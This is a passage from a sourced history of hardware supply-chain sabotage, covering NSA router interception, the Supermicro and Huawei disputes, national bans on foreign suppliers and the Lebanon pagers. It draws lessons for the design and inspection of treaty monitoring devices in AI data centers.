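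Antiy is right about the gap. The file fast16.sys is dated July 2005, and the attackers registered an internet address for Stuxnet four months later, in November. Symantec puts the gap at about two years because it counts to the time when Stuxnet became active. The 2005 date may be wrong, since a programmer can falsify it, and McDonald and colleagues found unreliable dates in most of the early Stuxnet code. Symantec's researchers checked part of the analysis themselves, and the charge of psychological warfare doesn't make it wrong, though the timing may have suited Washington.

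SentinelOne's researchers see fast16 as an early sign of sabotage aimed at expensive computing of national importance, which would now include AI training. A monitoring device could do this sort of damage only if it could change the host's data. A network tap that receives a copy of the traffic cannot change the original, but one that the traffic passes through might be able to. Small errors in a training run would be much harder to notice than a power cut.

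### Power supplies and alleged explosives

Langner says that saboteurs had supplied Iran with altered mechanical and electrical equipment before Stuxnet. The best-known case concerns power supplies. In 2006 a failure at Natanz destroyed about 50 centrifuges, and in 2007 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that someone had tampered with imported power supplies. In January 2010 The New York Times reported that a foreign intelligence operation had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey.

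Albright and colleagues interpret the Turkish units as frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant and say the damage was limited. As reported, this case belongs in the middle grade. An Iranian official and an American newspaper gave broadly similar accounts, but poor workmanship is hard to rule out without a technical examination of the units.

A power supply was a good place for a payload because a centrifuge is easily damaged if it loses power suddenly. In *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Zetter's article on a later blackout at Natanz, Albright explains that the machines have to slow down gradually or vibration can tear them apart. Most servers, by contrast, would restart after a power cut, although the host would lose any unsaved work.

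The claims about explosives are weaker. In September 2012 Alaeddin Boroujerdi, who chaired the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said experts had found small explosives in equipment for the nuclear programme, and he blamed Siemens. The company denied it and said it had done no nuclear business with Iran since the 1979 revolution. Even if that is true, there could have been explosives in the equipment, because Iran also obtained Siemens equipment through other channels and someone could have altered it on the way without the company knowing. Albright and colleagues write that Siemens stopped selling Iran its controllers after inspectors found that Iran had probably diverted some to the nuclear programme, and that any later purchases would have involved smuggling.

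In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice-president, said that Iran had found explosives inside a centrifuge platform it had bought for the programme. He blamed sanctions, which forced Iran to buy through middlemen whom Israel could infiltrate, and compared the case to the pagers that had exploded in Lebanon four months earlier. Both explosives claims count as alleged because they came from officials with an interest in blaming foreign enemies, and neither came with evidence outsiders could check.

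Zarif's explanation still plausibly describes how such an operation could work. A country that buys secretly cannot easily ask the manufacturer for design documents or a second unit to compare, and it may not know who handled the shipment on the way. The host of a treaty device could demand the documents, a second unit and a record of who handled the shipment before letting the device into the building.

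## US interception of network equipment shipments, revealed in 2014

Iranian officials could only allege that someone had altered equipment on its way to them, but there is much better evidence that the National Security Agency (NSA) did this to other countries' purchases. One of the agency's managers described the practice in an internal newsletter article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (NSA, 2010). (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of other people's communications.) Edward Snowden leaked the article, and Glenn Greenwald published part of it in May 2014. Der Spiegel published a more complete version in January 2015 (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*).

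### What happened to an intercepted router

The newsletter describes four steps:

1. The agency intercepts servers, routers or other network devices on their way to a target.
2. It redirects them to a secret location.
3. Employees of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, install "beacon implants" in the devices.
4. They repackage the devices and put them back in transit to the original destination.

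Other American intelligence agencies helped. One photograph shows people carefully opening a package, and another shows the "load station" that implants the beacon. A box in the photographs bore the name of Cisco, a large American maker of network equipment, according to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015).

Greenwald (2014) wrote in *How the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers* that the agency repackaged devices with a factory seal. The newsletter mentions the repackaging but not the seal. Even so, a buyer would be wise to assume that Greenwald was right and not to treat an unbroken seal as proof that nobody has tampered with a device.

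Once the customer plugs the device in, the beacon sends a message to computers that the NSA secretly controls. NSA staff can then use the connection to explore the network and take what they want. The implant in the box can therefore be quite small, and much of the payload can arrive after the customer has finished inspecting the device. A host that took apart a sample of monitoring devices would learn what they contained on delivery, but not what someone might later send to the others.

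A beacon is also vulnerable because its signal must leave the building. The host could try to block the signal with a switch on the outgoing line, like the one in the test-ban protocol.

### A beacon in Syria

The newsletter's example is a shipment to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state company that ran the country's internet. The NSA knew that the devices were meant for the company's internet backbone, which carries traffic between the main parts of its network. Several months after the interception, a beacon called back, and the agency began to survey the network.

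The NSA unexpectedly found that Syria's mobile phone network, which it had never broken into before, used the same backbone. The agency could now automatically collect records showing who called whom and where they were. This led to similar records from other mobile networks in the region, and to a telephone switch from which it could collect the content of calls.

The NSA had planned the operation without knowing how much the implanted device could reach, and the host of a monitoring device could make the same mistake. If a sensor shares a network with the building's door locks or cooling controls, an implant may reach those too, even if the implant's makers did not know about them. Keeping a data center's layout secret would have hindered Stuxnet, but it offers less protection against an intruder who can explore from inside and decide what to do next.

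Buying from a non-American supplier would not have been enough to avoid interception by the NSA. The Intercept describes a 2013 slide about an operation against a network for classified phone calls, in which the agency intercepted equipment ordered from a manufacturer in China. Analysts had worked out in great detail how the target bought its hardware, according to the slide. Other countries have also run supply chain operations. According to an American intelligence wiki, France delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and by 2004 could read everything that passed through them.

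### How much the newsletter proves

The newsletter's author, a manager praising the office's own work, called these operations some of the unit's most productive, "because they pre-position access points into hard target networks around the world." The article ends by inviting readers to find out more. It gives neither the number of shipments, which could be dozens or thousands, nor the number of beacons that never called back. The Intercept concludes that supply chain operations seem to be rare compared with ordinary hacking over the internet. According to a 2007 NSA presentation, the hacking unit used them for "isolated or complex networks", a description an intelligence service might well apply to a guarded data center.

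The newsletter does not mention whether manufacturers knew. In *Internet security necessary for global technology economy*, a blog post from the week of Greenwald's revelations, Cisco's general counsel wrote that the company does not work with any government to weaken its products. The interceptions fit this denial fairly well, because an agency with a willing partner at the factory would have less need to open boxes in transit. They don't prove it, since a company could cooperate on one product and know nothing about another.

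The published material also gave Cisco's engineers little help in finding an implant. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, a notice from May 2014, points out that the material named no specific products and described no implant techniques. The company could only suggest general precautions, such as watching for unexpected traffic and unexplained commands.

The newsletter also describes no destructive uses, only spying. A spy who has gained access to a telephone network usually wants the network to keep working.

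### From reading traffic to stopping it

The access a spy needs is often enough to cause disruption too. *JETPLOW* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces an entry from the NSA's catalogue of implants for software of the same name, which targeted Cisco firewalls, devices that decide which traffic may enter or leave a network. The software changed the firewall's operating system each time the firewall started, and the agency could update it remotely. The entry describes only lasting access, but someone who can rewrite a firewall's operating system could presumably also make the firewall block all traffic or prevent it from starting.

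Cutting a country off from the internet may take very few commands. *Keeping Syria connected during war* (Madory, 2025) describes how the Syrian government wanted to cut the country's internet connections for a few hours before school exams in June 2016, to prevent cheating. Networks continually announce to their neighbours which internet addresses they can reach. A Syria Telecom engineer, whom Madory calls Mahmoud, wrote a script that made Syria's gateway routers stop announcing the country's addresses, so traffic from abroad could not reach them. Another script restored the connections when each exam began. An intruder with the same control over those routers could have run the same commands and then locked Mahmoud out.

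The danger from an implant depends on what the device can do in normal use. A router can forward or drop traffic, so an implant in it can do the same, but an implant in a clamp-on power meter cannot control the current.

### Did the NSA break a Syrian router in 2012?

On 29 November 2012 almost all of Syria lost its internet connection. Two years later, Wired magazine reported Snowden's claim that the NSA had caused the outage by accident. Snowden told the article's writer, James Bamford, that he had heard this from an intelligence officer. In this account, the hacking unit was trying to intercept the country's communications by installing an exploit in one of Syria Telecom's routers, but disabled the router instead.

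The story reached the public third-hand, and Madory calls it hearsay. It also describes an attempt to hack a router already in use, so even if true, it isn't an example of an intercepted shipment.

The technical evidence can't settle what caused the outage. Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, argued that day in *How Syria Turned Off the Internet* (2012) that somebody had changed the router settings. The Syrian government blamed a cut cable, but four cables connected Syria to the outside world, and Prince thought it unlikely that all of them had failed together. Mahmoud, who dealt with the outage, told Madory that by then the whole country depended on one 400-kilometre fibre route from Damascus to the coast, and that a link on it had lost power. If so, a single fault could have cut off the country, and Prince's argument about the four cables fails.

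King and Dainotti (2012) found in *Syria disappears from the Internet* that five blocks of Syrian addresses stayed reachable for several more hours, which fits poorly with Mahmoud's explanation. Perhaps they had some other connection. His account still seems the most likely, because he worked on the network and because power cuts were common during the war, but it comes from one engineer using a pseudonym. The NSA version is best treated as an unconfirmed rumour. Still, the accident it describes is plausible, and a host would have to allow for one like it even if the monitor wanted only to spy.

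### Cisco's complaint and its decoy addresses

On 15 May 2014 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that "we simply cannot operate this way" (Scuiletti 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). He asked for new "rules of the road" to limit what the government could do to American companies' products. Cisco had told investors that some customers in developing economies were delaying purchases because of the NSA scandal, according to Silicon UK's *Cisco’s Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*.

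By March 2015 Cisco was also sending equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) reports that John Stewart, the company's security chief, described the practice at a conference in Melbourne. He said an agency that did not know where a router was going would "have to target all of them". Some customers avoided couriers by driving to a distributor and collecting the hardware themselves.

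Like random selection, decoy addresses prevent the saboteur from knowing which unit matters. Suppose a distributor ships 1,000 similar routers in a month and an agency can secretly open 20 of them. If the agency can't tell which router is going to its target, it has a 2% chance of altering the right one. It could open more boxes, but each extra implant increases the risk that a customer will find one.

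The protection weakens if the agency can keep trying. With a 2% chance on each order, it would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 orders. Stewart also warned that a patient and capable team becomes more likely to succeed over time.

The calculation also assumes that the address is the agency's only clue. An invoice, a payment or an email about the order could identify the buyer, and the 2013 slide shows that the NSA studied how its targets bought equipment. The router could also be intercepted on its way from the decoy address to the customer. A decoy address doesn't protect against tampering at the factory or hacking after the router is installed.

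Nobody outside the NSA could tell how well the decoys worked. Cisco had examined some of its routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart admitted that the company did not know what such a chip would look like. The Americans had the same difficulty in Moscow until they took apart a bugged typewriter.

A false shipping address would do little to protect treaty equipment from the monitor, which supplies the devices and knows where they are going, but it might help against a third country that wanted to tamper with a shipment. The host and monitor could also buy ordinary parts, such as processors and power supplies, through distributors who don't know the parts are for a treaty. The KGB knew which typewriters were bound for the American embassy because they passed through Soviet customs with that destination. A shipment of parts with an ordinary commercial address would reveal much less.

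### The disputed chips on Supermicro boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had carried out a more ambitious kind of tampering by adding tiny chips to server motherboards at factories in China. The American company Supermicro sold the boards, and about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, were supposedly affected. The chips reportedly connected to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart or repair a server remotely. An implant there would be well placed to steal data and could probably also shut down the server.

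Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusually strong terms, and Supermicro said that an outside audit had found no malicious chips. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Two people quoted by name in the article, including the hardware trainer Joe FitzPatrick, later expressed scepticism about its conclusions. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

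Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He added that there were easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. The first argument is stronger because tampering at a factory, unlike intercepting chosen shipments, can leave evidence in many companies' server rooms, where their engineers might find it.

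Bloomberg returned to the subject in 2021 with more than 50 sources, most of them still anonymous. Schneier, in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes its report that 14 former officials knew of a long federal inquiry into Supermicro's products. The inquiry included an FBI investigation from around 2012, in which agents monitored the communications of a small group of the company's workers. One named source, the venture capitalist Mike Janke, said that two companies had examined tampered boards and confirmed the added chips. Tsai quoted Janke on his blog, and noted that the companies and the NSA still denied the story and that he would have expected more convincing details by then.

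Janke's statement is specific, but it concerns other people's work. An FBI investigation shows that officials were suspicious, not that they were right. The evidence for the NSA's interceptions, by contrast, includes the agency's own description and photographs. The Supermicro claim remains unproven, though it would become much stronger if independent specialists could examine one of the boards.

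Someone may have tampered with a board even though no such board has been made public. In a secret 2009 report quoted by The Intercept, American intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply chain operations reliably. The report was written a year before the newsletter celebrated the NSA's own supply chain operations.

Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed Bloomberg's story, still took the danger seriously. He proposed that the US government buy computers designed so that only the central processor has to be trustworthy, and have American companies make that part in the United States. A malicious chip elsewhere on the board then couldn't compromise the system's security. His proposal is narrower than the bans on foreign suppliers that several governments have adopted, and it might suit a monitoring device with one small processor,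 but it wouldn't protect against a power supply altered to start a fire.

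## National bans on foreign technology suppliers, 2012 to 2026

A government that distrusts a foreign supplier usually stops buying from it instead of searching its products for implants. Since 2012 the United States, Britain and China have all restricted foreign equipment or software on security grounds. In the cases below, none of them published evidence of an implant. The bans still help predict how a host might react to a rival's monitoring device, because governments gave reasons for most of them. Those reasons should be treated with some caution, since many of the companies also competed with domestic ones.

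| Action | Legal instrument | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US against Huawei and ZTE | Ban on federal purchases, 2018; FCC Covered List, from 2021 | China could use the companies to spy or disrupt networks | About $5 billion for small carriers |
| US against Kaspersky | Homeland Security directive, 2017; Commerce Department determination, 2024 | Russian jurisdiction, access to data, control of updates | Unknown |
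| Britain against Huawei | Policy announcement, 2020; Telecommunications (Security) Act, 2021 | US sanctions made future products too hard to assess | Up to £2 billion |
| China against Micron | Cybersecurity review, 2023 | "Relatively serious" security problems, not specified | Over a tenth of Micron's revenue at risk |
| China against Nvidia's H20 | Summons under cybersecurity and data laws, 2025 | Suspected tracking and remote shutdown | Unknown |
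| China against US and Israeli security software | Unpublished instructions, reported in January 2026 | Software could send confidential data abroad | Unknown |

### Huawei and ZTE in American networks

In October 2012 the House intelligence committee advised American network operators not to buy from Huawei or ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Its public report described no implant. The committee argued that Chinese law would oblige both companies to help the state if asked. It also thought testing their products would not remove the danger, because a device's behaviour depends partly on how people set it up and maintain it afterwards.

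In 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from buying the companies' equipment. Most later restrictions have gone through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. The law requires the FCC to keep a list of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List*, 2026). Security agencies decide which equipment poses that risk. The FCC then refuses to authorise new models, which keeps them off the American market.

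Removing equipment already in use was much slower. Small rural carriers had bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap, and they asked for about $5 billion to replace it. Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first and did not add the remaining roughly $3 billion until December 2024.

In the most specific public allegation against Huawei, Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update on an Australian telecoms network in 2012. The code reportedly copied traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Huawei denied this, and no government has published the code. If the report is true, inspecting the equipment on delivery would not have found the code, because it arrived later, like software sent through an NSA beacon.

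### An inspection center that Huawei paid for

Britain relied on inspection for almost a decade. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the company and the British government. It is the best available experiment in inspecting a distrusted supplier, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how it worked:

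- **Money:** Huawei owned the center and agreed its budget each year.
- **Staff:** The center had 38 people at the end of 2018. They needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and the government ran the vetting. One recruit failed it that year and had to leave.
- **Access:** The staff could read Huawei's source code. They worked in a building that both British and Huawei security teams had approved, and could set up copies of British operators' networks for testing.
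- **Control:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final word on which products the center examined. Its head chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.
- **Independence:** The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the work.

A host might like a similar arrangement, in which the monitor pays and the host's vetted engineers do the inspecting. But the inspectors in Banbury depended on Huawei for samples. In 2020, hardware arrived late for six of their nine requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board concluded that the delays did no harm.

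In 2018 the center completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and weak encryption. An attacker who knew of them and could reach the equipment might read users' traffic or disable part of a network. Some had persisted from earlier versions the center had already examined.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, a finding that Huawei quoted in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). John Gilmore, a veteran digital rights campaigner, argued in a post to a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020), that the center was finding problems typical of the whole industry. He may well be right, since few other suppliers have had a team of vetted specialists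 read their code for years. But the NCSC's finding is only modestly reassuring, because a deliberate backdoor would be hard to pick out among several hundred accidental defects, and a state that knew about those defects would have little need for one.

### Matching the source code to the product

The center had a more basic problem. Telecoms equipment runs a binary, the compiled form of a program, so reading the source code helps only if the binary came from that same code. The center therefore tried to check for what the board called binary equivalence:

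1. Take the source code that Huawei supplied.
2. Build a binary from it in Banbury, with the same tools and settings that Huawei used in China.
3. Compare the result with the binary that Huawei sold to British operators.
4. Account for any differences, since harmless details can vary from one build to the next.

The second step was the hardest. The center could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build computers, which contained leftovers from earlier projects. Some of the build tools could produce different binaries from the same source code on different runs. Components with the same version number had different contents. The board had limited confidence that Huawei itself knew what was in any given build.

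Britain had asked Huawei in 2010 to bring order to this process. The center described many of the problems again in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. Only one of the four products Huawei chose for a trial had a repeatable build by early 2018. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software their networks did not have.

The work was going better by 2020, when Huawei supplied eight builds that the center could match to their source code and promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain. So the obstacle was mostly bad engineering, which a determined supplier could fix. The board pointed out that even a perfect match would not have shown that the code was secure.

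The center's overseers became less confident over time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 the board could give only "limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, and it repeated that judgement in 2019. The report for 2020 noted that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the center reported that year, but found no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality.

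The board regarded these discoveries as a sign that inspection was working. Because the center knew about the defects, in an emergency the NCSC could direct repairs to equipment already in Britain. Politically, though, a supplier whose inspectors keep finding problems looks worse than competitors nobody inspects. A host that searched monitoring devices thoroughly would also find innocent mistakes, so an agreement would need a way to handle them without treating each one as an attack.

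### Why Britain banned Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in the country's networks, with the center's work as one of the conditions. In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that foreign factories using American technology could no longer freely make chips for Huawei, which would have to redesign its products around other chips. On 14 July Britain announced that operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and must remove it all from their networks by the end of 2027. The government expected the ban and its earlier limits on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

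The NCSC said it was concerned that the American rules would prevent it and the center from providing enough assurance about some products. The center knew the equipment Huawei had been selling, but the next generation would contain unfamiliar parts. Britain thus had a technical reason for the ban that did not depend on finding an implant.

American officials had also pressed Britain for years to exclude Huawei, and many of the governing party's members of parliament wanted a ban. It is hard to say how much the technical reason mattered to ministers, but it at least gave them a defensible basis for changing a decision that was less than six months old.

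The sanctions also disrupted the inspectors' work, because the center was then part of Huawei's British business, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the center into a separate company so that it could keep working. A third country could disrupt treaty monitoring in the same way by restricting the chips in a sensor or the tools for testing them, which is another reason for the parties to buy all the spares at the start.

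### Kaspersky's offer of source-code review

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, tried to keep its American customers by offering access to its code. The Department of Homeland Security had banned its products from federal networks in 2017, as Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services* recounts. News outlets reported at the time that Russian hackers had used the software to take classified files from an NSA contractor's computer, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products*. Kaspersky said that its software had recognised malicious code on the machine and uploaded it for analysis, as designed, and that the company then deleted the files.

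Even if true, that explanation would not reassure an intelligence agency. Antivirus software has to read every file on a computer and send suspicious ones to its maker, so a spy could use it without adding an implant.

Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. It opened centers where governments and customers could read its source code and updates, and moved the processing of some customers' data to Switzerland. It later offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department rejected the company's proposals and banned new sales from 20 July and all updates from 29 September.

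The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the Commerce Department's reasons. It was not asking whether the software worked well, or whether Kaspersky had done anything wrong. It asked whether Russia could use the software to harm the United States, and gave three grounds for thinking so:

- **Jurisdiction.** Russian law obliges the company to help the security services. Kaspersky did not dispute this.
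- **Access to data.** The software runs in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, and can reach everything on the machine.
- **Control of updates.** The company could send malicious code to chosen customers, or hold back the updates that protect them from someone else's.

Source-code review does little about any of these. A reviewer who approved one version of the code would know nothing about the next update, and no review could reveal that an update had been deliberately withheld. The department added that Kaspersky could tell Russian hackers which computers had which weaknesses without putting anything in its own code.

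The department also set a very demanding standard, rejecting the technical measures because none was "completely effective". This is close to the total confidence that MacArthur and colleagues thought a host would require. The department's detailed response to Kaspersky is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how carefully it considered each proposal.

In September 2024, as Kaspersky was leaving the American market, TechCrunch reported that some customers had found that an update removed Kaspersky's software and installed another company's antivirus program without asking them. Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in their protection.

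Britain had more time and better access than the United States, and the center in Banbury learned a great deal about Huawei's products. But both governments could inspect only the current product, not the next one. The American decision did not depend on the quality of Kaspersky's code, so a better review would probably not have changed it.

### Micron, security software and the H20

The Chinese government has given much less explanation for its restrictions. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, but it did not say what the problems were. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the products.

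A memory chip stores data and has no network connection of its own, so it would be difficult to use for spying. The announcement came seven months after the United States imposed sweeping limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and other companies could easily supply the memory. Retaliation seems the most likely explanation, though a secret technical finding is possible.

In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Officials reportedly feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. The United States had made much the same argument against Kaspersky's security software. China had not published the instructions, so outsiders know of them only from Reuters' anonymous sources.

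The dispute over Nvidia's H20 has more to do with monitoring AI. Nvidia designed this AI chip for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors and provide documents. It noted that American politicians wanted exported chips to report their location, and said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely.

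Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer also argued against the American proposals, saying that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. China published no evidence of a hidden function in the H20, but its suspicion had some basis, because a bill before Congress would have required exported chips to verify their location.

The dispute was also commercial. The summons came about two weeks after Washington said it would let H20 sales resume. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September the newspaper reported that regulators had told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip after concluding that domestic chips were now comparable, although the quality of domestic chips has no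 bearing on how dangerous a backdoor would be.

The H20 case is a warning for designers of treaty devices. A chip that reports its location is a kind of monitoring device, and China called location reporting a security risk when American politicians proposed requiring it. China might accept the same function in a device that it helped design and that also monitored American data centers, but there is no precedent for this.

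### From named companies to whole categories

The United States has recently gone beyond naming suppliers. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, describes the list's expansion to entire categories of foreign-made technology. The FCC added foreign drones in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. (An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses.)

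The FCC also tightened the older restrictions. In June it extended its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models (Deng, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*, 2026), though owners could keep using them. At that point companies could still legally sell a phone in the United States with a Huawei-designed chip (Alper and Jackson, *US telecoms watchdog to vote on barring sales of devices with parts*, 2026). In July the FCC voted to bar devices with key hardware from listed Chinese companies (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026).

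On 29 October the FCC voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Earlier measures applied to products rather than to the laboratories that test them. A government that will not accept a rival's laboratory for ordinary consumer electronics is very unlikely to accept its certificate for a sensor in an AI data center, so a host will want to do the teardown itself.

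The evidence behind the router ban concerned security flaws, not implants. The government cited Chinese hacking campaigns, including Volt Typhoon, that had exploited vulnerabilities in routers. But the US Justice Department had said in 2024 that most of the hijacked routers in Volt Typhoon's network were made by two American companies, Cisco and Netgear, and were too old to receive security updates.

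The FCC still allows existing foreign-made routers to receive critical software updates under a general waiver, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026). The government had cut off Kaspersky's updates because a hostile supplier could abuse them, but it evidently decided that leaving millions of routers with unrepaired flaws would be more dangerous.

### How much of this is trade?

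Chinese commentators say trade is much of the reason for the bans. A report in the state-run Global Times called the ban on Chinese parts a "protectionist escalation" and quoted experts who thought politics mattered more than evidence (Ma (2026), in *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*). Zhou (2026), in *Small Agency, Big Reach*, reports a Chinese institute's theory that Washington uses the FCC because measures from the Commerce Department would be more likely to upset trade talks.

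These sources have an obvious interest, but American lawyers who advise affected companies describe something similar. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the FCC's work "security-driven industrial policy". The requirements for exemptions are the best evidence of this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a company seeking an exemption must disclose its owners, its parts and the origin of its software, all of which a security reviewer would want to know. It must also submit a timetable for moving production to the United States.

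A plan for a future factory does not make a router now on sale any safer. The rules for inverters are even odder, because soon after listing them the government exempted certain foreign-made models that qualified for a tax credit meant to encourage American manufacturing. Qualifying for the credit has no obvious bearing on whether someone in Beijing could switch an inverter off remotely.

The government can reply that domestic production is a security measure, because a foreign state has less power over a factory in Ohio than over one in Shenzhen. That is a fair point about future supply and tampering. The security explanation also fits the Kaspersky case, where there was no large American purchase to protect and the reasons concerned Russian law and control of updates. Trade rivalry explains the breadth of the 2026 measures better than it explains the decision on Kaspersky.

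The US government considered restricting new Chinese models of optical transceivers, but a ban would have been expensive, and the FCC left transceivers out of the equipment rules it completed in September 2026. These parts turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over optical fibre, and large AI data centers need huge numbers of them. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2025, according to the Korean news report *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026).

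A transceiver carries the data center's own traffic, so on security grounds it should worry the government more than a toy robot. The FCC could still add it to the list. For now, the United States accepts a risk in its most valuable computing facilities because avoiding it would slow their construction. This suggests that states fear foreign hardware less than their bans imply. Governments ban products most readily when they can buy a substitute, and a host that refused every monitoring device would have no easy substitute.

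### Which objections would apply to a simple sensor

Several of the objections to Huawei and Kaspersky would be much weaker for the imaginary power meter from the start of this history if the two sides designed it jointly, stored its program in memory that nobody can rewrite, and gave it no internet connection.

The objection about updates would largely disappear. A government could still order the meter's makers to help it, but the makers could not change a meter already in the host's building. Legal pressure would matter mainly before delivery, when joint design, random selection and teardown offer some protection. Nobody could repair flaws remotely either, so if engineers found a serious one, the parties would have to replace the memory chips or the meters and repeat the random selection each time.

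Britain's difficulty with source code should also be manageable. Huawei's products contained enormous amounts of software from many teams, whereas a power meter might need a few thousand lines of code. Each side could build the program separately and compare the result with the contents of a meter's memory chip. The two sides would have to agree on the exact build tools in advance, since Huawei's tools were a large part of Britain's difficulty.

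Monitoring devices differ in how much data they can access. The case against Kaspersky rested heavily on its software's ability to read everything on a computer, so that argument applies much more to a network tap than to a clamp-on meter. A host could reasonably accept the meter and refuse the tap.

Some objections would apply even to the meter. The monitor's engineers would know its weaknesses and could pass them to hackers, as the Commerce Department feared Kaspersky might. Joint design would at least give the host the same knowledge. The monitor would also learn something about the building from installing and reading the meters.

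The American definition of a banned inverter covers only models that can communicate, including over a wired connection, or that can accept a part that lets them do so. The exclusion of inverters with no such link supports the idea that governments worry most about remote access. A monitoring device would always need some link to report its readings, and any link may raise the same concern. The host would need to control that link, as the test-ban protocol allowed.

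Trade rivalry would affect the meter differently, because the host has no domestic meter industry to protect. But its AI companies may want to escape monitoring altogether, and a security objection would be a convenient way to ask for that. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what evidence justifies removing a device and how quickly the host must produce that evidence.

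None of the governments in these cases gave a hidden explosive as its reason, and fixed software would be no protection against one.

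## The exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed armed group and political party in Lebanon, exploded across Lebanon and Syria. Its two-way radios exploded the next day. Israel had sold Hezbollah thousands of working devices with explosives inside, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged responsibility that November. Governments that ban foreign equipment usually say they fear other kinds of sabotage, such as spying or remote shutdown.

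Most accounts of the operation come from Israeli officials and retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. These accounts differ on dates and who deserves the credit, and Hezbollah has published little of its own investigation. The outline is well established, but many of the details come only from Israeli sources.

### A borrowed brand and several front companies

Mossad began getting the radios into Lebanon in 2015, before the pagers, and used them for nine years to listen to Hezbollah while keeping the explosives in reserve, according to The Washington Post (2024). The Israeli military calls the operation a joint project with Mossad, according to Fabian's *IDF says it helped plan exploding pager operation*. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two retired agents appearing under false names said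 Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 radios from shell companies, at a price high enough to avoid suspicion.

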